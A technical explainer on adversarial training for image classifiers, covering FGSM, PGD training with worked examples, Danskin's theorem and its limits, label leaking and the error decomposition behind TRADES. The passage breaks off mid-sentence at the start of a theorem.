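# Adversarial training with PGD, TRADES and MART: how it works and where its protection ends

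## Adversarial examples and the idea of training on them

Adversarial training is a method for making a machine-learning model harder to fool. During training, an algorithm slightly alters some or all of the inputs, within a fixed limit, so that the model tends to get them wrong. The model then learns to give the right answer on the altered inputs. Most of the research concerns image classifiers, where three forms of the method have become standard: PGD training (2017), TRADES (2019) and MART (2020).

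PGD adversarial training, TRADES and MART don't fully solve the problem, but few other defences have proved resilient. The taxonomy of attacks on machine learning by the US standards agency NIST (2025) lists only three classes of defence that have: adversarial training, randomized smoothing (which takes the most likely prediction when random noise disturbs the input) and formal verification of a model's output. Adversarial training takes a lot of computing time, and the model usually loses some accuracy on ordinary data. *Robust Alignment* (2026), a paper on that loss of accuracy, reports that researchers still widely regard adversarial training as the most effective practical defence.

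### What a classifier computes

A classifier takes an input $x$, which for an image is a list of pixel values, and returns a probability for each class. The last step of the network, the softmax, turns raw scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. For a photograph of a cat, a network might return 0.90 for "cat", 0.06 for "dog" and a total of 0.04 for all other classes. The class with the highest probability is the prediction.

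Training needs a number for how bad an output is. The usual choice is cross-entropy loss, which for one example with true class $y$ is

$$L(\theta, x, y) = -\log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the network's parameters, and $p_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability the network gives the true class. The loss is about 0.1 when this probability is 0.9 and about 2.3 when it is 0.1, and it grows without limit as the probability approaches zero.

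Ordinary training computes the gradient of this loss with respect to $\theta$, which gives the rate at which the loss changes with each parameter, and then adjusts the parameters slightly to lower the loss. An attacker can instead hold $\theta$ fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the input, $\nabla_x L$. This gradient has one entry per pixel value, giving the rate at which the loss would rise if that value increased slightly. The attacker can then use it to change the pixels in a way that raises the loss.

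### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change to an image that would switch a network's answer. Given an image $x$ and some wrong class $l$, they wanted the shortest change $r$, in Euclidean length, for which the network labels $x + r$ as $l$ while every pixel stays in its valid range. Solving this exactly is hard for a neural network. So they used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser, to minimise

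$$c\,|r| + L(\theta, x + r, l),$$

a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss on the wrong label, and searched over the weight $c$ for a solution that carried the label $l$.

The search succeeded on every network and every image they tried, usually with changes that a person could hardly see. They named the results adversarial examples. (Attacks on simpler models are older: NIST dates adversarial examples against linear spam filters to 2004, and credits Biggio and colleagues with finding a gradient-based attack independently in 2013.)

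Whether a change to an image fools a network depends much more on the direction of the change than on its size. Szegedy and colleagues reduced the accuracy of two small networks with hidden layers from near-perfect to zero on their training images of handwritten digits, using changes that averaged about 0.06 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. Random noise of size 0.1 caused no errors in either network. Even with noise of size 1, which left the digits barely readable, the classifier still got 51% of them right.

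The examples also carried over from one network to another. The second network's error rate on examples made for the first ranged from 2% to 87%, depending on the pair. This transfer lets an attacker build examples on their own model and use them against one they cannot inspect.

The same paper describes an early attempt to train on adversarial examples. The researchers kept a pool of them, refreshed it continually and mixed it into the training data. A small network's error on ordinary digits fell below 1.2%, against 1.6% with the usual training. These figures measure ordinary accuracy, not resistance to adversarial examples. The idea did not spread because running L-BFGS inside the training loop was too slow.

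### Threat models, norms and budgets

A claim that a model is robust needs a threat model, which states what an attacker may change, by how much, and what the attacker knows. The perturbation set contains every altered version of an input that the threat model allows. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017), which introduced PGD training, made this specification the starting point of its defence.

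For images the limit is nearly always a norm, a single number for the size of a change $\delta$:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single entry.
- The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the change, the square root of the sum of its squared entries.
- The ℓ1 norm is the sum of the absolute changes.

The budget, written ε, is the largest value of the norm that the attacker may reach.

Two datasets recur throughout this research. MNIST has 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images of handwritten digits, each in greyscale with 784 pixels. CIFAR-10, which Krizhevsky describes in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, has 60,000 colour images of 32 by 32 pixels in ten classes, 10,000 of them for testing.

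The most common budget on CIFAR-10 is ε = 8/255 in the ℓ∞ norm. The PGD, TRADES and MART baselines in *TASER* (2026), a paper on a smoothness penalty, all use it. Each pixel in a colour image has a red, a green and a blue value, which are whole numbers from 0 to 255 that researchers rescale to run from 0 to 1. A budget of 8/255 lets each value change independently by up to 8 levels in either direction, so a red value of 120 can end up anywhere from 112 to 128. A change of 8 levels is about 3% of the full range, and on most images a viewer would notice little. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with 17 options (fewer near 0 or 255). The number of allowed versions of one image has nearly 3,800 digits, so nobody can check them all.

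The choice of norm makes more difference than it might seem to. Take two changes to a CIFAR-10 image, with values on the 0-to-1 scale:

| Change | ℓ∞ | ℓ2 | ℓ1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 3,072 values move by 8/255 | 0.031 | 1.74 | 96.4 |
| One value moves from 0 to 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

An ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows a faint change spread over the whole image but forbids a single bright dot. An ℓ2 budget of 1 does the reverse. Training a model against one budget may never expose it to the kind of change that only the other allows.

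Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly, and robust accuracy is the share it still classifies correctly under a stated attack and budget. A better attack might succeed where a weaker one failed, so robust accuracy against any particular attack is only an upper bound on worst-case accuracy. For this reason, researchers later adopted AutoAttack, a fixed set of four attacks, as a common minimum test.

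Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows about the model. A white-box attack can use the model's parameters and gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker lacks this access and instead queries the model and observes its outputs, or transfers examples from a substitute model. Real attackers are more often in the black-box position, but a defence that works only while its parameters stay secret is hard to trust, so most testing is white-box.

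### The fast gradient sign method

Adversarial training became practical once adversarial examples could be generated with little computation. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) developed a way to do this in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, based on their explanation of why such examples exist. They argued that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, whereas the common guess had been that they are too irregular.

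A linear model multiplies each input value by a weight and adds up the results. If it has 3,072 inputs and every weight has size 0.1, moving each input by 8/255 in the direction that increases the sum raises the sum by about 9.6. If the directions are chosen at random, the contributions mostly cancel and the typical shift is about 0.17, which is why random noise has little effect. A change that is tiny in every coordinate can therefore have a large effect if its signs are chosen to match those of the weights. Deep networks are not linear, but designers build them from nearly linear parts because those are easier to train, and the hypothesis was that this makes the networks linear enough for the same effect to occur.

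The attack follows directly. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes

$$x_{\text{adv}} = x + \varepsilon \cdot \operatorname{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big).$$

$L(\theta, x, y)$ is the loss on the true label. Its gradient $\nabla_x L$ gives, for each pixel value, the direction that raises the loss and how steeply. The sign function keeps only the direction, as +1 or −1 (or 0 where the gradient is exactly zero). Multiplying by ε turns each nonzero sign into a step of size ε, and adding the result to $x$ gives the attacked image. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review, describes a final step that clips any value outside the valid pixel range.

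Discarding the steepness is correct for the ℓ∞ norm, which limits the change to each pixel value separately. If the loss were linear, the best attack would change every pixel value by the maximum amount. FGSM finds the worst point in the perturbation set for a linear classifier such as logistic regression, but for a deep network it takes only one step based on a linear approximation of the loss, so the true worst case may lie elsewhere.

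The fast gradient sign method needs only one gradient computation per image. Goodfellow and colleagues tested it on MNIST with ε = 0.25, a large perturbation budget that still leaves the digits readable to people. A maxout network, a type of neural network popular at the time, misclassified 89.4% of the attacked digits, with an average confidence of 97.6%.

They then trained on it. Their loss gives equal weight to the clean input and its attacked version:

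$$\tfrac{1}{2} L(\theta, x, y) + \tfrac{1}{2} L(\theta, x_{\text{adv}}, y).$$

The attack runs against the current network at every training step, so the examples change as the model does. This training reduced error on FGSM examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Control networks trained on random noise of the same maximum size still failed on 86% to 90% of FGSM examples, so the benefit evidently came from the attack and not from seeing altered images in general. The fix was partial, since the trained network's average confidence was still 81.4% when it misclassified an attacked digit. The 17.9% error rate is also for FGSM, the same attack used in training.

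### ImageNet, and the first sign of a limit

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, took the method to ImageNet, a far larger collection of photographs. They trained Inception v3, a standard image network of the time, replacing half of each batch with attacked images. Instead of plain FGSM they mostly used a one-step variant that pushes the image towards the class the model considers least likely. For testing they added iterative attacks, which take many small steps and recompute the gradient after each one. These are the accuracies at a budget of 8 pixel levels:

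| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 78.4% | 77.6% |
| One step towards the least likely class | 27.2% | 74.5% |
| Many steps towards the least likely class | 1.8% | 3.0% |
| Many steps away from the true class | 26.4% | 23.5% |

The trained network did almost as well against the one-step attack as on clean images. Against iterative attacks with the same budget, it did about as badly as a network with no adversarial training. These attacks stayed within the perturbation set that the training was supposed to cover, so a larger budget or an unfamiliar norm cannot explain the failure. One-step training had taught the network to resist little more than one-step attacks.

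Kurakin and colleagues found that training with a fixed budget ε made the network robust only to that value, so they drew a new ε at random for each training image. They also tried training on iterative examples, without benefit, and suggested that much larger models might be necessary. A year later, Mądry and colleagues returned to this question by treating training as a min-max problem, in which the model minimises the loss that the strongest allowed attack can cause.

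### Classical attacks and prediction-only losses

All the attacks so far are classical adversarial examples, which are small, norm-bounded changes to a classifier's input at test time. In data poisoning, the attacker instead tampers with the training process, typically by inserting or modifying training examples. Many other test-time attacks can't be described by a small norm, such as stickers on a road sign or extra words in a spam email. Researchers have extended adversarial training to some of these settings, including language models attacked with jailbreak prompts (requests worded to get around a model's safety training), as described in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026). PGD training, TRADES and MART were made for the classical case.

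PGD training, TRADES and MART are prediction-only, meaning that their losses constrain only the model's output probabilities. PGD training minimises cross-entropy on attacked inputs. TRADES combines cross-entropy on clean inputs with a penalty on the KL divergence between the clean and attacked outputs, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another. MART reweights similar terms according to how the model handles the clean input. None of these losses has a term for the model's saliency map, for example, which shows the pixels that most influenced the decision. *Explanation-Guided Adversarial Training for Robust and Interpretable Models* (2026) cites earlier work in which imperceptible changes to the input badly distorted the map without changing the prediction. A model with perfect robust accuracy could still be vulnerable to this kind of attack.

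Adversarial training requires choosing which attacks to train on: a norm, a budget, an algorithm for searching the perturbation set, and an output to protect. Mądry and colleagues could guarantee that no allowed attack will succeed if the loss is small over the entire perturbation set. But nobody can search the entire set, and the guarantee doesn't cover attacks outside it, so how a model handles the attacks left out of training remains an open question.

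## Training on inputs found by projected gradient descent

To train a robust classifier, Mądry and colleagues looked for the parameters $\theta$ that solve

$$\min_\theta \rho(\theta), \qquad \rho(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\Big[\max_{\delta \in S} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big].$$

$S$ is the set of allowed changes, for example every $\delta$ whose entries are all at most ε in size. The maximum inside the brackets is the loss on the worst allowed version of one image, and the expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages it over the data distribution $\mathcal{D}$. The attacker's task is the inner problem of finding that maximum for a fixed network, while the trainer's is the outer problem of finding parameters that make the average small. Min-max problems of this kind go back to the statistician Abraham Wald in 1939. FGSM is a one-step attempt at the inner problem.

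A small value of $\rho$ would be a strong guarantee. If the cross-entropy loss on an input is below log 2, about 0.693, the network gives the true class more than half of the probability and so predicts it. When the worst-case loss for an image is below this threshold, no allowed change can make the network misclassify it, whatever algorithm the attacker uses. Because $\rho$ is the average worst-case loss, a value of 0.07 means that at most about one image in ten can have a worst-case loss at or above the threshold.

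The formula covers only changes in $S$, so $\rho$ could be close to zero even if a slightly larger change, or one of a different shape, fools the network on every image. Even within $S$, a low measured loss can mean either that the network is robust or that the search missed the most harmful changes.

Cross-entropy is only a proxy for classification error. Suppose an image has two allowed versions in a three-class problem. On the first, the network gives the true class 0.34 and the other classes 0.33 each, so its prediction is correct and the loss is 1.08. On the second, it gives the true class 0.45 and one wrong class 0.55, so its prediction is wrong but the loss is only 0.80. An attack that maximises cross-entropy picks the first version and misses the error. For this reason, *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) starts from the number of errors and derives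 a two-level problem instead of the min-max one. In *Robustness Guarantees for Adversarially Trained Neural Networks*, Mianjy and Arora have the attack maximise a lower bound on the error, which let them prove that the inner search converges, but only for two-layer networks.

### The algorithm

To solve the inner problem, Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent (PGD). For the ℓ∞ norm, one step is

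$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_{x+S}\big(x^t + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}(\nabla_x L(\theta, x^t, y))\big).$$

The step size α is smaller than ε. The projection $\Pi_{x+S}$ returns the result to the nearest point of the perturbation set, which for the ℓ∞ norm means clipping each value to within ε of the original. (The search climbs the loss, so strictly speaking it is descent on the negative loss.) A training update then runs as follows:

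1. Take a batch of images and add a random change within the budget to each.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to each image, and move every pixel value by α in the direction that raises the loss.
3. Clip every value that has moved more than ε from the original.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there have been $K$ steps in total.
5. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to $\theta$ on the final images, with their original labels, and update the parameters.

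The iterative attack that Kurakin and colleagues used on ImageNet is nearly the same as PGD, but it starts from the unaltered image. PGD's random start means the network trains on a different attacked version each time an image is reused. Mądry and colleagues therefore saw no benefit in restarting the search several times within one batch.

For CIFAR-10, "Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" used 7 steps of size 2 with ε = 8, all on the 0-to-255 scale. Each pixel value can then vary within an interval 16 levels wide, and seven steps can move it up to 14 levels, so the search can cross most of the interval from any starting point. For MNIST, the paper used 40 steps of size 0.01 with ε = 0.3, on the 0-to-1 scale.

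Each of the $K$ attack steps needs a forward and a backward pass through the network, as much computation as an ordinary training update. With $K = 7$, the attack and the update together take about eight times the usual computation. Haldar and Song (2023), in *On Neural Network Approximation of Ideal Adversarial Attack and Convergence of Adversarial Training*, point out that the search starts from scratch for every new sample, and train a second network to produce the attacks directly. *Adversarial Coreset Selection for Efficient Robust Training* (2022) saves time by training on a selected part of the data. Other researchers returned to one-step attacks, which need even less computation.

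### A worked example

As a worked example, let a linear classifier have weights $w = (2, -1)$, and let the input be $x = (0.5, 0.2)$ with label $y = +1$. The margin is $y\,w^\top x = 2 \times 0.5 - 0.2 = 0.8$, and the prediction is correct whenever the margin is positive. The logistic loss, which is cross-entropy for two classes, is $\log(1 + e^{-0.8}) = 0.371$.

The gradient of the loss with respect to the input is about $(-0.62, 0.31)$. Its signs are −1 and +1, so the attack lowers the first input and raises the second. With a budget of 0.1, steps of 0.04 and no random start, PGD does this:

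| Step | Before projection | After projection | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | (0.50, 0.20) | 0.80 |
| 1 | (0.46, 0.24) | (0.46, 0.24) | 0.68 |
| 2 | (0.42, 0.28) | (0.42, 0.28) | 0.56 |
| 3 | (0.38, 0.32) | (0.40, 0.30) | 0.50 |

The third step overshoots the budget in both coordinates, and the projection brings the point back to a corner of the allowed square. Further steps end at the same corner.

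No search could do better. A change $\delta$ shifts the margin by $w_1\delta_1 + w_2\delta_2$. Since each $\delta_i$ lies between −ε and ε, the term $w_i\delta_i$ can't go below $-\varepsilon|w_i|$, and the attacker can reach that value in every coordinate at once. The worst-case margin is therefore

$$y\,w^\top x - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert_1,$$

where $\lVert w \rVert_1 = |2| + |-1| = 3$ is the ℓ1 norm of the weights.

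| ℓ∞ budget | Worst-case margin | Worst-case loss | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.8 | 0.371 | correct |
| 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.474 | correct |
| 0.3 | −0.1 | 0.744 | wrong |

Goodfellow and colleagues derived this formula for logistic regression. Their model for telling handwritten 3s from 7s misclassified 1.6% of clean digits and 99% of digits perturbed with ε = 0.25.

For other norms, the attack lowers the margin by ε times a different measure of the weights. *A Novel Plug-and-Play Approach for Adversarially Robust Generalization* (2022) proves this for norms in general. The measure is the Euclidean length of $w$ (here 2.24) for an ℓ2 budget and the largest absolute weight (here 2) for an ℓ1 budget. With a budget of 0.3, the margin would fall to 0.13 under ℓ2 or 0.2 under ℓ1, so the prediction would stay correct, whereas the same classifier fails under an ℓ∞ budget of that size.

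Adversarial training of this model minimises $\log(1 + \exp(\varepsilon\lVert w\rVert_1 - y\,w^\top x))$. This resembles weight decay, which adds a penalty on large weights to the loss. But Goodfellow and colleagues note that the penalty here is inside the loss, so it fades once the model is confident enough for the loss to flatten out, whereas ordinary weight decay keeps shrinking the weights.

### Danskin's theorem

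Solving the outer problem requires the gradient of a maximum. PGD training treats the attacked image as a fixed training example, even though the worst allowed image changes when $\theta$ changes. The usual justification for this is a theorem that Danskin published in 1967.

Write $g(\theta, \delta) = L(\theta, x + \delta, y)$ for the loss after a change $\delta$, and $\phi(\theta) = \max_{\delta \in S} g(\theta, \delta)$ for the worst case. Suppose that $S$ is compact (for a norm budget it is), that $g$ is differentiable in $\theta$, and that this gradient is continuous in both $\theta$ and $\delta$. Then the rate at which $\phi$ changes in a direction $h$ is

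$$\phi'(\theta, h) = \sup_{\delta \in \delta^*(\theta)} h^\top \nabla_\theta\, g(\theta, \delta),$$

where $\delta^*(\theta)$ is the set of all changes that reach the maximum. If there is only one such change, $\nabla\phi(\theta)$ equals the ordinary gradient of the loss at that change. A trainer can find the worst input, hold it fixed and differentiate as usual.

The linear example confirms this. At ε = 0.1 the worst input is (0.4, 0.3). The gradient of the worst-case loss formula with respect to $w$ is $(-0.151, -0.113)$, the same as the gradient of the plain loss on a training example at (0.4, 0.3). One update with a learning rate of 1 moves the weights to (2.151, −0.887) and raises the worst-case margin from 0.5 to 0.59.

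Deep networks break the theorem's conditions in two ways, as Mądry and colleagues acknowledged. The networks use ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged, and max-pooling units, which keep only the largest of several values. Both have kinks where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues argued that the kinks make up a vanishingly small part of the space, so training will never land on one.

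The second, more serious problem is that PGD finds local maxima, while the theorem is about global ones. They answered that a local maximum is the global maximum of some smaller region $S'$, so the update still makes progress against an attacker confined to $S'$. This claim is much weaker than the original one about $S$. *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* (2023) warns that the gradient can be misleading when the search ends far from the maximum, and that in practice people stop the search early. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) also concludes that the theorem doesn't strictly apply, but adds that the training works well anyway, at least against the type of change used in training.

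Mądry and colleagues missed a third problem. They stated as a corollary that a step against the gradient at any maximiser lowers the worst-case loss. They proved that the worst-case loss rises along the gradient, but assumed that it falls in the opposite direction. The assumption holds when there is one maximiser but can fail when there are several. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gives a counterexample in which the update raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate.

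This can happen with just two tied maximisers. Suppose the gradient of the loss with respect to two parameters is (1, 2) at one attacked input and (1, −2) at the other. A small step of $t$ times −(1, 2) lowers the first loss by $5t$ but raises the second by $3t$, so the maximum loss rises. A step of $t$ times −(1, 0), which uses the average of the two gradients, lowers both losses by $t$. In general, a trainer has to consider every weighted average of the gradients at the maximisers. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives this set in its version of the theorem, which assumes the loss is convex in the parameters.

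Latorre and colleagues used this correction to build a method called Danskin's Descent Direction. It collects several adversarial examples for the same inputs and looks for the best combination of their gradients, according to *Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024). *Finding Actual Descent Directions For Adversarial Training* reports that on CIFAR-10, robustness rose faster early in training than with PGD in networks with smooth activation functions and no batch normalisation (a layer that rescales signals within each batch). PGD training still did better in networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation. Latorre and colleagues say that current theory can't explain why, so the case for PGD training rests mainly on experiments.

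### How good the inner search is

The loss of a deep network has many local maxima in the perturbation set, and a search could get stuck on a poor one. Mądry and colleagues tested this by running PGD from 100,000 random starting points around the same image, for several test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, until the loss levelled off. For each image, the final losses were close together, with no outliers. This was true of both ordinarily trained and PGD-trained networks, although the PGD-trained networks had much lower losses.

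The runs ended at different points, about as far apart as random points in the perturbation set and in directions nearly at right angles to each other. Along a straight line between two end points, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed well above the loss at a random point. An image therefore has many separate worst cases of about the same severity, and PGD finds one of them from almost any starting point.

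Mądry and colleagues conjectured from this that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only the gradients of the loss with respect to the input, would find much higher losses than PGD. They compared limiting attackers to gradients with the assumption in cryptography that an attacker has only polynomial computing time. If the conjecture holds, a network trained to resist PGD resists every first-order attack within the budget.

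The 100,000 restarts all used the same algorithm and loss function, so they provide little evidence about what a different attack could find, and Mądry and colleagues allowed that isolated higher maxima might exist. A small difference in loss can also determine whether an image near the decision boundary is misclassified. Their MNIST network classified 93.2% of digits correctly under 40-step PGD with one start per digit, but 90.4% with 20 starts.

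### The original results

For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained a residual network (a standard deep design for images) and a version with layers ten times wider. They trained each of them in three ways. These are the white-box accuracies at ε = 8:

| Network | Training | Clean | FGSM | PGD, 7 steps | PGD, 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Ordinary | 92.7% | 27.5% | 1.2% | 0.8% |
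| Standard | FGSM | 87.4% | 90.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Standard | PGD | 79.4% | 51.7% | 47.1% | 43.7% |
| Wide | Ordinary | 95.2% | 32.7% | 4.1% | 3.5% |
| Wide | FGSM | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Wide | PGD | 87.3% | 56.1% | 50.0% | 45.8% |

The wide PGD-trained network kept 45.8% accuracy under the 20-step attack, compared with 3.5% for the ordinarily trained one, but its clean accuracy was about 8 points lower. It kept 46.8% under an attack that maximises a loss designed by Carlini and Wagner instead of cross-entropy. Its accuracy was higher on 7-step PGD examples transferred from another network, at 64.2% for examples made on an independently trained copy and 86.0% for those made on a copy with ordinary training. Mądry and colleagues called the robustness significant but "still far from satisfactory".

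A year earlier, Kurakin and colleagues had trained on iterative attacks and seen no benefit. The new results showed that such training can work, but they came from images far smaller than ImageNet's.

Results on MNIST were much better. A network with two convolutional layers reached 98.8% accuracy on clean digits and 89.3% under the strongest attack tried, 100-step PGD with 20 restarts at ε = 0.3. Researchers have since retested both models with stronger attacks.

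The network's first layer partly explains the MNIST result. Only 3 of its 32 filters did anything, and each of them simply scaled the image and applied a threshold. MNIST pixels are nearly all black or white, so a threshold in between removes most changes of up to 0.3. Mądry and colleagues built the same features into a network by hand, without adversarial training, and PGD fooled it on every test image, so thresholds alone can't account for the robustness. The thresholds are also closely fitted to the ℓ∞ budget, because a threshold can't remove a change that flips a single pixel from black to white. The adversarially trained network's accuracy drops sharply soon after the budget passes 0.3, and its robustness under other norms has to be tested separately.

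### Network size

A robust classifier has to separate the whole box of allowed changes around each image, which can require a much more complicated boundary than separating only the clean images. Mądry and colleagues therefore expected robust networks to need more capacity, and tested this on MNIST by repeatedly doubling the size of a very small network.

When trained with PGD, the smallest networks predicted the same class for every digit, even though ordinary training could make them accurate. The worst-case loss fell as the networks grew. On CIFAR-10, where there were only two sizes to compare, making the PGD-trained network ten times wider raised its clean accuracy by 7.9 points but its accuracy under 20-step PGD by only 2.1. The extra capacity mostly restored clean accuracy that adversarial training had reduced.

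Kurakin and colleagues saw a similar trend on ImageNet when they varied the number of filters in Inception v3 from half to double the usual number. Among adversarially trained networks, larger ones lost a smaller share of their accuracy to one-step attacks. The trend had exceptions under iterative attacks, and no network came close to its clean accuracy against them.

### Why training on FGSM failed

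In the table, the networks trained on FGSM were more accurate on images attacked with FGSM than on clean ones (95.1% against 90.3% for the wide network), but they misclassified every image attacked with PGD.

Kurakin and colleagues had already observed the first part of this on ImageNet and named it label leaking. Their network trained on FGSM scored 76.6% on clean images and 88.7% on FGSM images with a budget of 8. FGSM uses the true label to compute its change, and a single step alters the image in a simple, predictable way, so the network can learn to recognise the alteration and use it to predict the label. They define a label as leaked when the network correctly classifies an adversarial example made with the true label but misclassifies the corresponding one made without it.

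Kurakin and colleagues also found label leaking in the MNIST network that Goodfellow and colleagues had trained, where it affected up to 79 of the 10,000 test digits. Nobody had noticed because at most budgets the attack caused many more errors than the leaking hid. The effect disappeared when the attack didn't use the true label. It also disappeared when the attack took many steps, presumably because its output was then harder to predict. Kurakin and colleagues recommended against measuring robustness with FGSM or any other one-step attack that uses the true label.

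Label leaking explains only part of the failure. The ImageNet network that fell to 3.0% under an iterative attack had trained on one-step attacks towards the least likely class, which don't leak the label. One step explores very little of the perturbation set, so the network can lower its loss at the few points FGSM reaches and stay vulnerable at the rest. Testing with a small random change before the FGSM step didn't reveal the problem, as the wide FGSM-trained network still scored 95.0%. Mądry and colleagues found that with small budgets the loss is often close enough to linear that FGSM and PGD arrive at similar examples, in which case FGSM is a reasonable attack to train on.

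### Replacing the search

PGD searches around each image separately. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, argue that this wastes some of the attack's strength. They replace the fixed budget with a price: the attacker may move an image $\hat{x}$ any distance, but pays in proportion to the squared distance, and so maximises

$$L(\theta, z, y) - \lambda \lVert z - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2$$

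over all images $z$. A very large λ makes this easy to solve, because only one maximum remains, but the attacked images then hardly differ from the originals. At useful values of λ the search again has many local maxima.

The argument uses optimal transport, the theory of how to move one collection of points onto another while minimizing a total, in this case squared distance. An optimal attack must be cyclically monotone, meaning that no re-pairing of the original images with the attacked ones could reduce that total. Separate searches can violate this condition. In a two-dimensional example from the paper, two points climb to different maxima on opposite sides, for a total squared distance of 36.6. Swapping their destinations would reduce the total to 28.0.

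The paper proposes two replacements for the separate searches. Multi-start particle ascent pools the points found for all the images in a batch. It moves each image's search to the pooled point that is best for that image, resumes the gradient search from there, and alternates between these two steps. The other method trains a second network to produce the attacks. This network computes a convex function of its input, and the gradient of that function gives the attacked image, so every attack the network can produce is cyclically monotone.

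Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues compared the methods on CIFAR-10 with ℓ2 attacks at ε = 0.5. These figures aren't comparable with the ℓ∞ results above.

| Training | Clean | AutoAttack | Run time |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 90.05% | 50.26% | 659 s |
| Separate searches with a price on distance | 90.08% | 48.86% | 1,320 s |
| Multi-start particle ascent | 91.39% | 54.47% | 3,612 s |
| Convex attack network | 91.41% | 57.71% | 4,037 s |
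| Unconstrained attack network | 89.46% | 44.27% | 11,051 s |

Neither penalizing distance nor using a network to produce the attacks helped on its own. Only the methods that enforce cyclical monotonicity produced gains, which supports the paper's explanation. However, these methods took five to six times as much computing time as PGD training, and the comparison didn't give PGD training the extra time for a longer search or more restarts. The researchers weren't trying to beat the best robust models, which use further techniques that could be combined with theirs.

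The paper also gives a reason why a better search should lead to a better classifier. If the loss is convex in the parameters, the trained model's worst-case loss exceeds the best possible one by at most the sum of two terms. One shrinks as training goes on, and the other is the average amount by which the attacks used in training fell short of the maximum possible loss. A deep network's loss isn't convex in its parameters, so the bound is not proven for the CIFAR-10 models and only motivates using a better search.

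## TRADES and MART

PGD training uses only attacked images, and it has no setting for how much clean accuracy to trade for robustness. The wide CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues trained lost about 8 points of clean accuracy, and a trainer who wanted to lose only 4 could adjust little except the attack. In *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019), Zhang, Xing and colleagues split the robust error into two parts and built a loss, TRADES, that puts an adjustable weight on one of them. MART, published in 2020, uses a similar penalty but concentrates it on images the network gets wrong or is unsure of.

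### Splitting the robust error

The theory behind TRADES covers two classes, with labels −1 and +1. The classifier gives each input a score $f(x)$ and predicts the class that matches its sign. The inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary. Zhang and colleagues work with three error rates:

- The natural error $R_{\text{nat}}$ is the share of unaltered inputs that the classifier gets wrong.
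- The robust error $R_{\text{rob}}$ is the share of inputs with at least one allowed version that the classifier gets wrong.
- The boundary error $R_{\text{bdy}}$ is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of the decision boundary, so that some allowed change brings the score to zero or reverses its sign.

The robust error is the sum of the other two:

$$R_{\text{rob}}(f) = R_{\text{nat}}(f) + R_{\text{bdy}}(f).$$

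This is because every input that counts towards the robust error belongs to either the natural error or the boundary error, but never both. It belongs to the natural error if the classifier gets the unaltered input wrong. Otherwise, some allowed change must make the prediction wrong, so the input belongs to the boundary error. A classifier with 90% clean accuracy and 50% robust accuracy therefore has a natural error of 10% and a boundary error of 40%.

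Lowering one part can raise the other. In an example by Zhang and colleagues, the inputs are numbers spread evenly between 0 and 1. Stripes of width ε divide this interval, and the true class alternates from one stripe to the next. With ε = 0.1, an attacker can move an input from 0.13, which is positive, to 0.03 or 0.23, which are both negative.

| Classifier | Natural error | Boundary error | Robust error |
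|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the stripes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Always answers "positive" | 1/2 | 0 | 1/2 |

The first classifier labels every clean input correctly, but every input lies within ε of a neighbouring stripe, so an attacker can always reverse its answer. The second is wrong on half of the inputs, and no attack can raise that error rate because the classifier gives every input the same answer.

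No classifier can have a robust error below 1/2 here. Each input $x$ in a negative stripe can be paired with the input $x + \varepsilon$ in the positive stripe to its right, and the attacker can turn either input into the other. To be robust on $x$, the classifier must output "negative" at both points, but to be robust on $x + \varepsilon$, it must output "positive" at both. It can therefore be robust on at most one input in each pair, so it fails on at least half of all inputs.

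The striped example is extreme because the attacker can move an input to a place where its true class is different. A change of 8/255 should not turn a photograph of a cat into one of a dog, and the classes in the usual image benchmarks are further apart than that. The example proves that clean and robust accuracy can conflict, but researchers disagree about whether they have to conflict on real images.

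### A bound on the robust error

An error rate is a poor training loss because a tiny change in the parameters usually leaves the number of mistakes unchanged, so the gradient gives no direction. Training needs a smoother substitute, called a surrogate loss. For two classes, it is a function φ of the product $f(x)y$, which is positive when the prediction is correct. One example is the hinge loss, $\phi(\alpha) = \max(1 - \alpha, 0)$.

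Zhang and colleagues require the loss φ to be classification-calibrated. This means that wherever one class is more likely than the other, a score with the wrong sign must have a strictly higher average loss than the best possible score. Otherwise, minimising the loss could lead to the wrong classifier. The hinge and logistic losses meet this condition.

Their first theorem then bounds the robust error. For any data distribution, any classifier and any λ > 0,

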